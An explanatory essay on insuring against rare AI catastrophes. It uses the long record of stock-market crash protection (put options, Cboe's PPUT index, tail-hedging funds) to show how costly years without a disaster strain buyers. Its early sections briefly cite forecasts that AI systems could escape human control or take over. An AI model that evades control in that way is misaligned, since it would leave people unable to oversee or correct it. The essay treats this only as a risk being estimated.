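# Paying for insurance against rare AI catastrophes before they happen

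## What does it mean to insure against a rare AI disaster?

Insuring against a rare disaster means paying a small, certain cost every year for protection against a large loss that may never come. A household does this when it buys fire insurance, and a government does it when it stockpiles smallpox vaccine. Both can find the payments hard to justify, because the disaster usually does not happen and after a decade or two they have little to show for the money. Insurance against an AI catastrophe is even harder to justify, because nobody has lived through one.

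The AI disasters that raise this problem would hurt a whole society at once. Someone might use an AI system to build a biological weapon or to attack computer networks on a huge scale. AI systems that run parts of the power grid, the payment system or the hospitals might fail together. Or people might lose control of AI systems, with no clear way to get it back. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI written by insurers and AI researchers, sets a rough threshold for such events at losses above $50 billion, which private insurers can hardly cover. It puts the direct health losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone at more than $10 trillion.

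### How likely is it?

Estimates vary widely. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their answers as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The institute also asked four leading AI models a similar question. Their median estimates were 0.01% for the next 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050.

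Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a much higher estimate. He puts the chance of an AI takeover within a year at about 10%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). His three-year figure is near 50%, but it assumes that the AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). His one-year estimate is a thousand times the AI models' estimate for roughly the same 12 months. Some of that gap comes from the difference in the questions, since a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, but wording probably doesn't explain all of it.

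The size of the event matters as much as the choice of expert. For a much smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median expert estimate of 62% by 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, gave 70%, and the general public gave 35%. These probabilities are too high to call such a disaster rare. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, estimates at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. But its definition of catastrophe is broad and includes any of more than a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of privacy.

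Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe may not mean much. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but then said that nobody really knows how to estimate it sensibly. Harford objects that the usual way to check forecasters, setting a deadline and waiting, does not work when the forecast is the death of everyone who might check it. Anyone buying protection still has to choose a probability, explicitly or implicitly.

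### Prevention, preparedness and payment

People use the word "insurance" for three quite different purchases.

Prevention lowers the chance that the disaster happens. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld it from the public and gave operators of critical infrastructure early access so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. By Trout and colleagues' count, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shipped 423 security fixes that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025. Nobody will be able to tell which of those fixes, if any, stopped a serious attack.

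Standing preparedness reduces the damage a disaster does, but not the chance that it happens. It consists of people, equipment, plans and legal powers kept ready, such as stored protective masks, engineers who can run a power grid by hand, offline backups, and an official with the authority to order a data centre to shut down. Some of it is cheap. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe an exercise in which the US Treasury invents a terrorist attack each year and makes insurers estimate what it would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. The insurance programme that runs the exercise costs $4 million to $7 million a year, and they want a version for AI. Most preparedness costs far more than an exercise like this, and all of it decays over time, as when masks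 expire or engineers retire.

Financial transfer pays money after a disaster, through an insurance policy, a catastrophe bond (whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster occurs) or a government's promise to cover losses. It doesn't prevent the disaster or reduce the damage. This is what most people mean by insurance, and it works very well for ordinary losses. When a house burns down, the town around it still has builders, timber and spare rooms that the insurer's money can pay for.

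An insurance claim loses value as the disaster grows. Money can't buy a vaccine that no laboratory has developed or electricity from a grid that is down everywhere. An insurer that sold cover to thousands of firms may face all their claims in the same week and go bankrupt. A catastrophe that kills everyone leaves nobody to collect. Even in much smaller disasters, insurance covers only part of the loss. Trout and colleagues estimate that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $150 billion in today's money, of which destroyed property made up $42 billion and lost lives $14 billion. Most of the rest came from frightened people and firms reducing their activity, which a property policy does not cover.

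Paying victims after a disaster can still help. After a $100 billion cyberattack, for example, they would need cash, and the rest of the world would have things to sell them. Insurance can also encourage some prevention, because an insurer can charge careful customers less. Nuclear insurers vary their prices by up to about 40% based on what safety engineers find at a plant. For the worst AI disasters, though, money has to be spent beforehand to do good, so insuring against them has to mean mostly prevention and preparedness.

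### What the yearly bill contains

A premium is what someone pays each year for protection, whether the money goes to an insurer or maintains emergency capacity. It depends partly on the expected loss, which is the annual hazard (the probability that the disaster happens in a given year) multiplied by the damage. For example, if a region has a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would cost it $10 billion, its expected loss is $100 million a year. This is a long-run average, since in any given year the region loses either nothing or $10 billion.

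An insurer that charged $100 million would go broke. It has staff to pay and investors to reward, and it has to hold capital against the bad year. Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula for pricing AI cover. It starts from the expected loss (severity times probability times how much the customer uses AI) and adjusts for the type of system and the industry. It then multiplies by a factor for accumulation risk, the danger that one cause hits many customers at once, and divides by one minus the profit margin. Leave out the adjustments for system and industry, set the accumulation factor at 1.2 and the margin at 20%, and the region's premium is

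$100 million × 1.2 ÷ 0.8 = $150 million a year.

The $50 million above the expected loss is the loading. It is what protection really costs, on average, once the payouts have come back.

The loading for AI could be large, but nobody knows how large. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of the AI that businesses deploy, so a single defect could produce claims from many businesses at once. Trout and colleagues think this danger is still low or manageable, because insurers can refuse to cover such failures, but they expect it to grow quickly. The hazard is also a guess, because insurers normally estimate it from past losses and, as Carpenter and colleagues point out, there are none from AI catastrophes.

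Spending on prevention and preparedness includes no insurer's margin. It also doesn't pay out money after a disaster, so its yearly cost should be compared with the damage it averts on average. That damage can be much larger than the cost. In an interview with Gilson (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones argues that even a 1% risk of extinction would justify very large spending.

Traders call the money a hedge loses in years without a disaster "carry bleed." In the example, the bleed is the whole $150 million premium, while the loading is $50 million. The bleed shows up in the accounts every quiet year. The loading appears only in an average that includes the disaster, and a buyer who has not yet had a disaster has no such average. Anyone who judges the policy by its bleed will think it costs three times what it does.

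Protection can also have basis risk, which means it might not pay although the buyer has suffered the loss. This is easiest to see in contracts that pay when a measurement crosses a threshold. If a hospital's policy pays only once a cloud outage lasts 72 hours, and service returns after 60, the hospital bears the whole loss. AI adds a problem of proof, since a policy against AI disasters pays only if someone can establish that AI caused the loss. Trout and colleagues show that this is awkward even in small cases. To decide whether a fault lay in the underlying model or in the software built around it, an investigator may have to rerun the original requests on the model alone, using logs that exist only if somebody demanded them in advance. Preparedness has basis risk too. A stockpiled vaccine may be for the wrong virus, and the power to shut down a country's data centres doesn't help if the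 dangerous system is running elsewhere.

### The arithmetic of quiet years

If the annual hazard *h* stays the same from year to year, the chance of getting through *n* years without a disaster is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At a hazard of 1%, the chance of 20 years without a disaster is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The chance falls to one half after about 69 years.

The forecasts above cover different periods, but they can be compared by converting each to a constant annual probability. For example, a 10% chance over a decade is slightly more than 1% a year.

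| Annual hazard | Chance of 10 quiet years | Chance of 20 | Chance of 50 | Years until a disaster is as likely as not | An estimate of about this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 693 | Forecasting Research Institute experts, AI kills a tenth of humanity |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 69 | Hubinger, quoted by Harford, AI kills everyone |
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 36% | 34 | MIT survey, catastrophe from any one of 18 kinds of risk |
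| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% | 7 | Christiano, quoted by Constantin, AI takeover |

Spreading the risk evenly across years is a simplification. The AI models' forecasts, for instance, imply an annual risk that climbs from 0.01% in the coming year to an average of nearly 0.3% between 2030 and 2050. If Christiano is right, a long run of quiet years isn't a concern. The trouble with paying for protection arises in the middle of the table, where the risk is large enough to justify the money but small enough that most payers will never see the disaster.

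After 20 years, the region with the $150 million annual premium will have paid $3 billion, and there is an 82% chance that it will have received nothing. In that case, the policy will look like waste to the people who paid for it, even if it was priced fairly and bought for good reasons. A politician who cancels it at the start of a four-year term saves $600 million and has a 96% chance of leaving office before a disaster happens.

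Worse, a useless policy would look the same as a good one. After twenty years without an outbreak, the accounts are identical whether the warehouse holds working vaccine or empty boxes. Those years are also weak evidence about how likely an outbreak is.

### Why look at stock-market crashes?

Stock-market crash protection is an unusually good way to study what people do under these conditions, because many people have bought it for a long time, at known prices, against a disaster that did eventually come. Since the 1980s, investors have been able to buy put options on whole stock indexes, which let the holder sell at a fixed price after the market has fallen. The exchanges recorded the prices, so there are about 40 years of data on what investors pay each year for protection that usually brings no visible benefit. We can also check what the protection paid in the crashes of 1987, 2008 and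 2020 and, in some cases, who had given it up beforehand.

Crash protection is an imperfect parallel for insurance against AI disasters. It is purely a financial transfer, the kind of insurance that helps least in the worst AI disasters, and it works because markets and money survive a crash. Crashes also come every decade or so, so the wait is much shorter than the 69 years in the example. The investors' record therefore doesn't show whether a vaccine store or a shutdown plan would work, but it is evidence of what it costs to keep paying and how long people manage it. If professional investors, with daily prices and several crashes in living memory, find it hard to keep paying through ten quiet years, a legislature paying for AI preparedness should expect to find it harder.

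## How do options protect against a crash, and why do they lose money in most years?

A put option is a contract that gives its holder the right to sell something at a fixed price, called the strike, until a set date, called the expiry. If the holder chooses to sell, whoever sold the option must buy at the strike, as the Options Industry Council's *Options Basics* explains. The holder doesn't have to sell, so the most they can lose is the premium, which is the price paid for the option.

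Suppose an investor has $1 million in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, and the index stands at 100. The investor buys a one-month put on the whole holding with a strike of 95. This put is 5% out of the money, meaning that its strike is 5% below today's price, so it pays only if the index falls by more than 5%. If the index ends the month at 97, the put expires worthless because the market price is above the strike. If the index ends at 80, the right to sell at 95 is worth 15 points, and the investor collects $150,000. (The seller of an index option pays the difference in cash, and no shares change hands.) The shares have lost $200,000, so the investor still bears $50,000 of the loss, like the deductible on a car insurance policy.

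A put with strike *K* pays max(*K* − *S*, 0) at expiry, where *S* is the index's level that day.

A put stops protecting the investor when it expires, so the investor has to buy a new one each time to stay protected, which traders call rolling. Each new strike is 5% below the index's level on the day of purchase. Cboe, the Chicago exchange that lists S&P 500 options, publishes an index that tracks this strategy's returns. Cboe's *PPUT Methodology* sets the roll for the third Friday of every month.

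### Premiums, payoffs and the break-even point

Suppose the 5% put costs 0.4% of the portfolio, or $4,000, each month. A year of protection then costs 4.8%, or $48,000. If the index falls 20% in a month, that month's put pays 15% of the portfolio, enough to cover 37.5 months of puts. The puts therefore break even if such a month happens about once every three years.

A put 20% out of the money is much cheaper because it pays out in far fewer months. Suppose it costs 0.05% a month, or 0.6% a year. If the index falls 30% in a month, the put pays 10%, which covers 200 months of premiums. The buyer therefore breaks even if such a fall happens about once every 17 years.

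| Fall in the index over one month | 5% put pays (costs 0.4% a month) | 20% put pays (costs 0.05% a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | nothing | nothing |
| 10% | 5% | nothing |
| 20% | 15% | nothing |
| 30% | 25% | 10% |
| 40% | 35% | 20% |

For any kind of protection, dividing the premium by the payout gives the break-even probability, at which the expected payout equals the premium. The region in the earlier example pays $150 million a year for cover against a $10 billion loss, so its break-even probability is 1.5% a year, while the true probability of the loss is 1% a year.

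Even a put priced to break even loses money in most years. If a 20% monthly fall comes once in 37.5 months on average, and nothing else triggers a payout, 72% of years contain no such fall, and in those years the investor loses the full 4.8%. For the deeper put, 94% of years have no payout, and the chance of a whole decade without one is 55%. Real 5% puts do somewhat better, since they also pay a little after falls of 7% or 10%, but they still lose money in most years. Advisorpedia's *The Cost of Tail Risk Protection* tested monthly puts on an S&P 500 fund from February 2005 to September 2015, and the protected portfolio did worse than the unprotected one in every year except 2008.

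### When the market falls slowly

A put protects only against a fall between the day it is bought and the day it expires, so an investor who keeps buying short-dated puts can still lose a great deal of money in a slow decline. Suppose the index falls 4% a month for six months, and each month the investor buys a new one-month put with a strike 5% below the current index. Each new strike is lower than the last, and none of the puts pays out.

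| Month | Index at the start | Strike | Index at the end | Put pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 96.0 | nothing |
| 2 | 96.0 | 91.2 | 92.2 | nothing |
| 3 | 92.2 | 87.6 | 88.5 | nothing |
| 4 | 88.5 | 84.0 | 84.9 | nothing |
| 5 | 84.9 | 80.7 | 81.5 | nothing |
| 6 | 81.5 | 77.5 | 78.3 | nothing |

The shares have lost about 22% and the puts have never paid out. Premiums of 0.4% a month bring the protected investor's loss to about 24%, which is worse than having no protection. This is basis risk, and it happens in practice. In the year to October 2022, the S&P 500 lost 15%, and an investor who had rolled one-month 5% puts lost a further 2%. *Who Wants Protection Like This?* (Haghani and White, 2022) attributes most of this to unlucky timing, meaning where the index stood when the old puts expired and the new ones began.

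A six-month put with a strike of 95 would have paid almost 17 in the example above. But longer puts cost more, and they can fail if the index rises before it falls. If the index climbs from 100 to 115 and then falls 15%, it ends at 97.75, which is still above the strike, so the put pays nothing. Wiggins (2019), summarising a study by Roni Israelov of the investment firm AQR, notes that this becomes more likely the longer the option lasts. The study, *Pathetic Protection*, used simulations and the Cboe index of rolled 5% puts. It found that puts limit losses well only if the fall coincides with the life of the option and the option carries no extra charge for risk, which is rare.

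The hospital in the earlier example could have the same problem if it had a series of 60-hour outages, because its policy has a 72-hour threshold.

### Why buyers have paid more than the expected payout

An option's price depends on how much the market is likely to move. Traders measure this by volatility, the standard deviation of returns scaled to a year. At an annual volatility of 19%, a typical monthly move is about 5.5% up or down, so a 5% put covers falls that are only slightly unusual.

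Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published the standard formula for option prices in 1973. It calculates a price from the level of the index, the strike, the time to expiry, the interest rate and the volatility between now and expiry. Only the volatility is unknown when the option trades, so traders take the option's market price and solve for the volatility that matches that price, called the implied volatility. The VIX combines the prices of many S&P 500 options into one estimate of volatility over the next 30 days, as Cboe's *Volatility Index Methodology* explains. Once those 30 days have passed, anyone can calculate the realised volatility, which is how much the market actually moved.

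The finance professor Oleg Bondarenko found that the S&P 500's implied volatility averaged 19.3% from 1990 to 2018, while its realised volatility averaged 15.1%, according to Cboe's *White Paper Shows Volatility Risk Premium Facilitated Higher Risk-Adjusted Returns* (2019). The gap of 4.2 percentage points is the volatility risk premium.

That gap makes a large difference to the price of a put. With interest rates at zero, the Black–Scholes formula prices a one-month 5% put at about 0.25% of the portfolio if volatility is 15.1%, and at about 0.5% if volatility is 19.3%. By this estimate, about half of the buyer's premium was loading. The formula leaves out sudden jumps and the tendency of volatile months to cluster, so half is only a rough figure. *The Reconfiguration Premium* (2026) finds a somewhat smaller share for contracts on variance, the square of volatility, where sellers kept 34%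 of the variance they sold from July 1998 to November 2025.

One explanation for the high prices is that fear leads buyers to overestimate the chance of a crash and overpay for protection. AQR, an investment firm that was arguing its clients should sell options, pointed to a long-running Yale survey that asks investors how likely a crash like those of 1929 or 1987 is within six months. In a typical survey, 66% of respondents put the chance above 10%, while the historical frequency is about 1%, according to CAIA's *AQR Makes the Case for a VRP Strategy* (2018). In AQR's model, selling 5% puts every month from 1996 to 2016, while offsetting the effect of ordinary market moves, earned 1.5% a year even after the payouts in 2008.

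Dew-Becker and Giglio (2025), in *The Decline of the Variance Risk Premium*, argue instead that puts were expensive because there were too few sellers. An investor can imitate a put by selling some of the index as it falls and buying it back as it rises. Dew-Becker and Giglio calculated what this would have earned in US shares since 1926. It would have softened every crash, and over the long run it would have cost no more than expected for a bet against the market. If investors in general had feared crashes enough to pay heavily for protection, the imitation should have been expensive too, but only the real puts were. High trading costs meant that few people could have carried out the imitation in practice, and for a long time few people other than specialist dealers could easily sell puts. The dealers therefore held a large, concentrated crash risk and charged for it.

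Then hedge funds began selling crash protection, and so did ordinary households, often without thinking of it that way. A household might buy a product from its bank that pays, say, 8% a year unless a stock index falls by 40%, in which case the household takes the loss. In effect it has sold a put. Calvet, Célérier and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Households Suppress the Price of Tail Risk?*, count more than $1 trillion of these products outstanding. When South Korean firms stopped issuing the ones linked to an index of Chinese shares in 2015, the implied volatility of puts 20% out of the money on that index rose by about three points compared with other indexes. Calvet and colleagues conclude that these households underrate the chance of a crash. The Yale respondents overrate it, but they were asked directly about crashes, while households buying these products were looking at the return.

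Using data to 2022, Dew-Becker and Giglio find that the overpricing of S&P 500 puts disappeared after about 2012. According to Harbourfront Technologies' *Is the VRP Still the Same Risk Premium?* (2026), a June 2026 version of the paper with data to 2025 reaches the same conclusion and adds that hedging deep losses has become much cheaper. In *The curious case of the missing volatility risk premium*, the volatility fund Capstone puts the average short-term premium since the Covid crash at zero.

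Yet Cboe's *Generating Income and Managing Risk* reports that the VIX was still 3.33 points above realised volatility on average between 2013 and 2023. The sources disagree mostly because they define overpricing differently. Shares rise on average, and a put gains when they fall, so a put loses money on average even if it is fairly priced. Cboe's raw gap includes that part of the loss, while Dew-Becker and Giglio subtract it and find that nothing significant remains.

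The loading on crash protection, which is the part of the price above the expected payout, has probably shrunk a great deal, so a buyer in 2026 may be getting a much fairer price than a buyer in 1996. Buyers will still lose money in most years, mostly because crashes are rare.

### Why protection costs most just after a crash

The S&P 500 fell 34% between 19 February and 23 March 2020, as Covid spread. On 27 April, MSCI's *Did hedging tail risk pay off?* (2020) used the prices of puts to calculate the market-implied chance of a further fall of 20% or more within three months. It was one in six, about five times as high as at the start of the year. A contract paying $100 after such a fall would have cost about $3 in January and $17 in April. These implied probabilities are higher than the true ones because buyers pay extra for safety, but MSCI thinks they are a fair guide to how the market's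 view changes.

Part of the increase was reasonable, since one volatile month often follows another. The rest came from supply and demand. After a crash, many more people want protection, and the dealers who usually sell it are short of capital. Calvet and colleagues note that regulation can force dealers to sell fewer puts in these periods, or even to buy them.

The price of a put also rises much faster than volatility does. In Advisorpedia's test, the VIX averaged 12% in the calmest quarter of months and 32% in the wildest. The Black–Scholes price of a one-month 5% put is about 0.1% of the portfolio when volatility is 12% and about 1.6%, sixteen times as much, when it is 32%. A year of protection at the higher price would cost nearly 20% of the portfolio. An investor who rolls puts every month has to pay the higher price straight after a crash. According to Advisorpedia, many of the market's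 best months come just after its worst ones, so the investor pays most for protection during the recovery.

Advisorpedia found that even in the calmest quarter of months, when puts look cheap, the 5% puts cost the investor about 2.5 percentage points a year compared with holding the shares alone. A low price is a bargain only if the market then moves more than that price implies. AQR's Israelov and Nielsen, whom Advisorpedia quotes, warn that "the calm before the calm" is more likely, meaning that a calm market usually stays calm.

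A government that waits for the first AI disaster before buying insurance would probably face the same problem. Demand would jump, and insurers that had just paid claims would have less capital to back new policies.

### What tail-hedging funds add

A tail-hedging fund loses a little in normal markets in order to gain a lot in a crash. In the examples in Dubach's *Long Volatility Premium*, investors typically give such a fund 1% to 5% of their portfolio. Anyone can buy put options with a strike price 5% below the market and replace them as they expire, so these funds have to offer something more.

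The main difference is the strike. At the prices in the first table, one put 5% out of the money costs as much as eight puts 20% out of the money. If the index falls 30% in a month, the eight puts pay 80% of the portfolio, while the single put pays 25%. If the index falls 20%, the eight puts pay nothing. Universa, the best-known of these funds, doesn't publish its method, but Advisor Perspectives' *Empirical Support for Tail Risk Strategies* (2020) infers that it buys stock index puts far out of the money.

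Funds also have rules for when to sell. An option can be sold any day until it expires, and after a sudden fall its market price can be far above what it will pay at expiry. Suppose the index drops from 100 to 85 in a week and implied volatility jumps to 60%. A put with a strike of 80 and three weeks left is still out of the money, but the Black–Scholes formula now values it at about 2.7. It cost 0.05, so it has gained more than fiftyfold. If the fund sells, it has cash while shares are cheap. If it keeps the put and the index is above 80 at expiry, it gets nothing. Dubach describes the usual rule, which is to sell part of the hedge after a crash and rebuild it when markets are calm again.

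Some funds try to reduce the cost of rolling by using longer-dated options and varying how many they hold. Newfound Research (2020) tested rules for deciding how many nine-month puts to hold. Rules based on volatility worked much better than rules based on recent price changes, but Newfound Research warns that the test included too few crashes for the results to deserve much weight.

Some funds instead buy futures on the VIX, which gain when expected volatility jumps. These also tend to lose value, because a VIX future usually costs more than the current level of the VIX and loses the difference as it nears expiry. The 7 Circles' *Tail Risk Strategies* summarises a State Street comparison in which one-month VIX futures cost investors 3.55 percentage points a year, puts 2.68 and five-month VIX futures 0.65. Trend-following cost least, at 0.21 points. A trend-following fund bets that prices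 of shares, bonds, currencies and commodities that have been rising or falling for some months will keep doing so. It has no guaranteed payout and can lose money in a sudden crash, but it can profit from a slow decline in which monthly puts never pay out.

None of these methods removes the losses in years without a crash, and some concentrate them. AQR's *Portfolio Protection?* (2020) argues that the funds with the largest gains in a crash are probably those that lose most or all of their clients' money in good times, perhaps several times over. A client who wants to stay protected has to keep sending such a fund more money after each loss.

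## What has crash protection cost over the long run?

An investor who held the S&P 500 from 1986 and bought a new one-month put 5% out of the money every month would have given up about 3 percentage points of return a year. Tail-hedging funds have also mostly lost money, except for short periods of large gains.

### Monthly puts since 1986

PPUT, the Cboe index that tracks this strategy, begins on 30 June 1986 and reinvests dividends. Bondarenko (2019), in *Historical Performance of Put-Writing Strategies*, found that it returned 6.64% a year to the end of 2018. Dubach reports that the plain S&P 500 returned 9.80% a year over the same period.

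Later figures can extend the comparison. YCharts' *CBOE S&P 500 5% Put Protection Index* lists PPUT at 2,039 on 21 January 2026, and Cboe (2026) gives the S&P 500's return for each year to 2025.

| Period | S&P 500 with monthly 5% puts | S&P 500 alone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1986 to December 2018 | 6.6% a year | 9.8% a year | 3.2 points |
| 2019 to 2025 | 14.0% a year | 17.3% a year | 3.3 points |
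| Whole period | 7.9% a year | 11.1% a year | 3.2 points |

(The PPUT figures in the last two rows run three weeks longer, to 21 January 2026.)

Because that gap compounds, $100 invested in June 1986 grew over almost 40 years to about $6,400 without puts and about $2,000 with them. PPUT has risen a little since, to 2,148 on 5 June 2026, according to Google's *CBOE S&P 500 PutWrite Index* page. Its average return is still about 8% a year.

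The gap was no smaller after 2018, although the overpricing of puts had probably disappeared by then. It probably persisted because shares returned 17% a year from 2019 to 2025, and even fairly priced puts lose money when shares rise. For the years to 2018, Bondarenko attributes a loss of 0.17% a month to PPUT's exposure to volatility risk. That is about 2 points a year, which is roughly the loading. Most of the remaining point or so comes from having less exposure to a rising market.

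### What the puts gave in return

The puts softened the crashes. PPUT's worst fall was 38.9%, compared with 50.9% for the S&P 500. In the 35 years to June 2021, the S&P 500 lost 6% or more in 35 months and PPUT did so in 18, according to Cboe's *Benchmark Indices Series* (2021). But the protection was uneven. Cboe lists six of the S&P 500's worst quarters but omits the last quarter of 1987, which belongs among them.

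| Quarter | S&P 500 | With monthly 5% puts | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2001 | −14.7% | −4.1% | 10.6 points |
| July–September 2002 | −17.3% | −9.1% | 8.2 points |
| October–December 2008 | −21.9% | +0.2% | 22.1 points |
| July–September 2011 | −13.9% | −8.0% | 5.9 points |
| January–March 2020 | −19.6% | 0.0% | 19.6 points |
| April–June 2022 | −16.1% | −13.1% | 3.0 points |

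The puts removed the whole loss in 2008 and 2020, but less than a fifth of the loss in 2022. The six quarters look similar in the S&P 500 column, so a buyer could not have known beforehand which kind of fall the puts would cover.

Buyers also had to wait as long as 80 months for PPUT to regain an earlier peak. Investors can reduce their losses without options by holding fewer shares and more cash. *Pathetic Protection*, the AQR study of this index, found that this usually limits losses better than buying puts.

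### How far to trust the figure

Cboe launched PPUT in August 2015 and calculated its returns for the previous 29 years from old option prices. Cboe warns that such back-tests may not match real trading and may leave out fees and taxes, so a real buyer would probably have done slightly worse. Another calculation gives a similar result. Klement's *Against Cassandras* reports that since 2004 the S&P 500 has returned 9.2% a year alone, 6.6% with monthly puts 5% out of the money, and 7.0% with quarterly puts 10% out of the money.

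A bigger problem is the small number of crashes. The Evidence-Based Investor notes that 36 years of data on puts contain only four major falls in shares, while a record of 222 years contains eight. The next 40 years could easily be worse than the last 40, but they would have to be much worse for these puts to come out ahead. The unprotected investor ended with about three times as much money, and a 5% put limits the loss in any one month to about 5%. The S&P 500 would have to fall by about 70% in a single month to erase that lead.

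Cboe publishes the prices at which its indices buy their options. A one-month put struck 5% below the index cost 0.44% of the index in January 2026, 0.67% in February and 0.96% in March. A year of protection costs about 5% of the portfolio at the January price and more than 11% at the March price. Between the February and March purchases, the index fell almost 5%, roughly to the February put's strike. That put had cost 46 index points and would have been worth 17 at the index's level later on the morning of the March purchase. The March put cost 63 points.

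### AQR's test of puts on their own

PPUT combines puts with shares, so its return can be good even when the puts do badly. AQR's 2020 paper *Tail Risk Hedging* looked at puts separately, comparing out-of-the-money index puts with trend-following funds. The blog The Irrelevant Investor quotes the paper's main result, that the puts lost money in every decade over about 35 years. That period included the 1987 crash, the 1998 Russian debt crisis, the September 2001 attacks, Lehman Brothers' failure in 2008, the Covid crash and two bear markets in which shares lost about half their value.

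A loss in every decade is stronger evidence than a loss over the whole period, because one unusually calm stretch can't explain it. Even someone who kept buying puts for ten years, through at least one crisis, didn't make a profit on them. AQR sells trend-following funds and prefers them to puts in this paper, so it has an interest in the result. But the PPUT figures support the same conclusion, and they come from Cboe, which earns fees when people buy puts.

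Vineer Bhansali, who runs the tail-hedging firm LongTail Alpha, objects that such tests hold every put until it expires, whereas a manager could sell after a jump in price. Bendiksby and Eriksson (2021) tested a simple version of his idea in *Tail-Risk Hedging*, a master's thesis at Copenhagen Business School, using S&P 500 option prices from 1996 to 2020. They spent 1.5% or 3% of the portfolio a year on three-month puts and sold each put once its price reached 2.5, 5, 7.5 or 10 times what they had paid. All eight versions returned less than the S&P 500 alone, and they found little evidence that the puts reduced the largest losses. They don't rule out that a more skilful manager, or puts further out of the money, would do better.

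AQR has also estimated that tail-hedging strategies would break even only if the S&P 500 fell 20% in a single day at least once a decade, according to Fox Business' *A Decade After Crisis, Investors Have Stopped Hunting for Black Swans* (2017). That is a probability of about 10% a year. When the article appeared, such a fall had happened only once, on 19 October 1987.

### What tail-hedging funds earned

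Simple tests on index puts leave out any skill a manager adds. Eurekahedge, a hedge fund data company, and Cboe publish an index of the returns of tail-hedging funds. Rzepczynski (2020), in *CBOE Eurekahedge Tail Risk Hedge Fund Index*, calculated that this index lost 2.65% a year from the end of 2007 to August 2020. The total loss was about 29%, even though the period favors these funds by starting just before the 2008 crash and ending just after the Covid crash.

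Someone who bought at a worse time lost far more. The index peaked in September 2011, after the crisis in the euro area, and had fallen 55% by September 2017, Fox Business reports. That is about 13% a year. It gained 44.29% in the first three months of 2020, according to Hedgeweek's *Long volatility and tail risk hedge funds post strongest Q1 returns* (2020), but an investor who has lost 55% needs a gain of 122% to recover. Even if the funds had lost nothing between 2017 and 2020, someone who bought at the 2011 peak would still have been down 35%.

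The index probably overstates what clients earned, because hedge funds choose whether to report their results to the database. A new fund can wait until it has good results to show, and a failing fund can stop reporting before its worst months. But some successful funds stay out because they don't need new clients, which lowers the average.

The 44% gain in 2020 is also misleading because it includes only funds that were still open. AXA Investment Managers had closed its tail-risk fund years earlier, and the Swiss firm Unigestion had closed one in 2010. A client who paid for protection from 2010 to 2015 and then saw the fund close would have taken the losses and missed the 2020 gain.

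Rzepczynski's figures also end too early to include the slow fall of 2022.

### A fund anyone can buy

Most tail-hedging funds accept only large investors. The Cambria Tail Risk ETF is an exchange-traded fund, so anyone with a brokerage account can buy it. Its published price also avoids the problem of voluntary reporting. The fund holds mostly US government bonds and spends a small part of its money on S&P 500 puts, buying more when they are cheap and fewer when they are expensive. At the end of 2025, it held 94.3% in ten-year Treasury bonds, 2.3% in puts and the rest in cash. Cambria (2025) warns buyers to expect a loss in most years when shares rise.

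From its launch in April 2017 to the end of 2025, the fund lost 6.84% a year, or 46.16% in total. In 2026 it had lost another 10.5% by 1 December, according to Trackinsight's *Cambria Tail Risk ETF*. If that figure leaves out dividends, which came to about 3.5% over the previous year, the loss after counting them is nearer 7%. Either way, an investor who has held the fund since launch has lost about half their money, even though the period included the Covid crash, the kind of disaster the fund is meant to pay out on.

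The fund's bonds probably earned about 1% a year, even though bond prices fell sharply when interest rates rose in 2022. This is a rough estimate from interest rates, because Cambria doesn't divide the fund's loss between bonds and puts. The yield on ten-year Treasuries was about 2.3% when the fund opened and about 4.2% at the end of 2025. A rise of that size lowers the price of a ten-year bond by roughly 15%, or a little under 2% a year over the period, but interest added nearly 3% a year.

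On that estimate, the bonds caused none of the loss since launch. The puts lost about 7% of the fund's value a year, and Cambria's fee took another 0.59%. The bonds caused perhaps a fifth of the more recent loss. In the five years to the end of 2025, the fund lost 8.91% a year, while ten-year Treasuries lost about 2% a year.

Gains on the bonds can also hide the cost of the puts. In 2025 the fund gained 5.74%, while shares returned 17.9%. Bonds had a good year and probably earned more than the fund's entire gain.

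### Man AHL and Capula

Results for individual funds are harder to find because most report only to their clients. Fox Business reports that one large fund, the British firm Man Group's AHL Tail Protect, lost 45% between its launch in 2009 and September 2017, or about 7% a year. These figures start after one crash and stop before the next, so they show the steady losses from holding protection but almost none of the gains from a crash.

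Capula, another London firm, had $3.7 billion in its tail-risk fund. The fund gained 11% in 2011 and lost 14% in 2012. It then lost money in three of the next four years and was down 6.7% in 2017 when the article appeared. These funds still lost far less than VXX, a listed product that gains when volatility jumps, which lost 98% in five years.

### Two ways to measure the cost

The fund's loss of 7% a year is a share of the money the investor put into protection, while PPUT's gap of 3.2 points is a share of all the wealth protected. To compare them, one has to know how much of the investor's wealth is in the fund.

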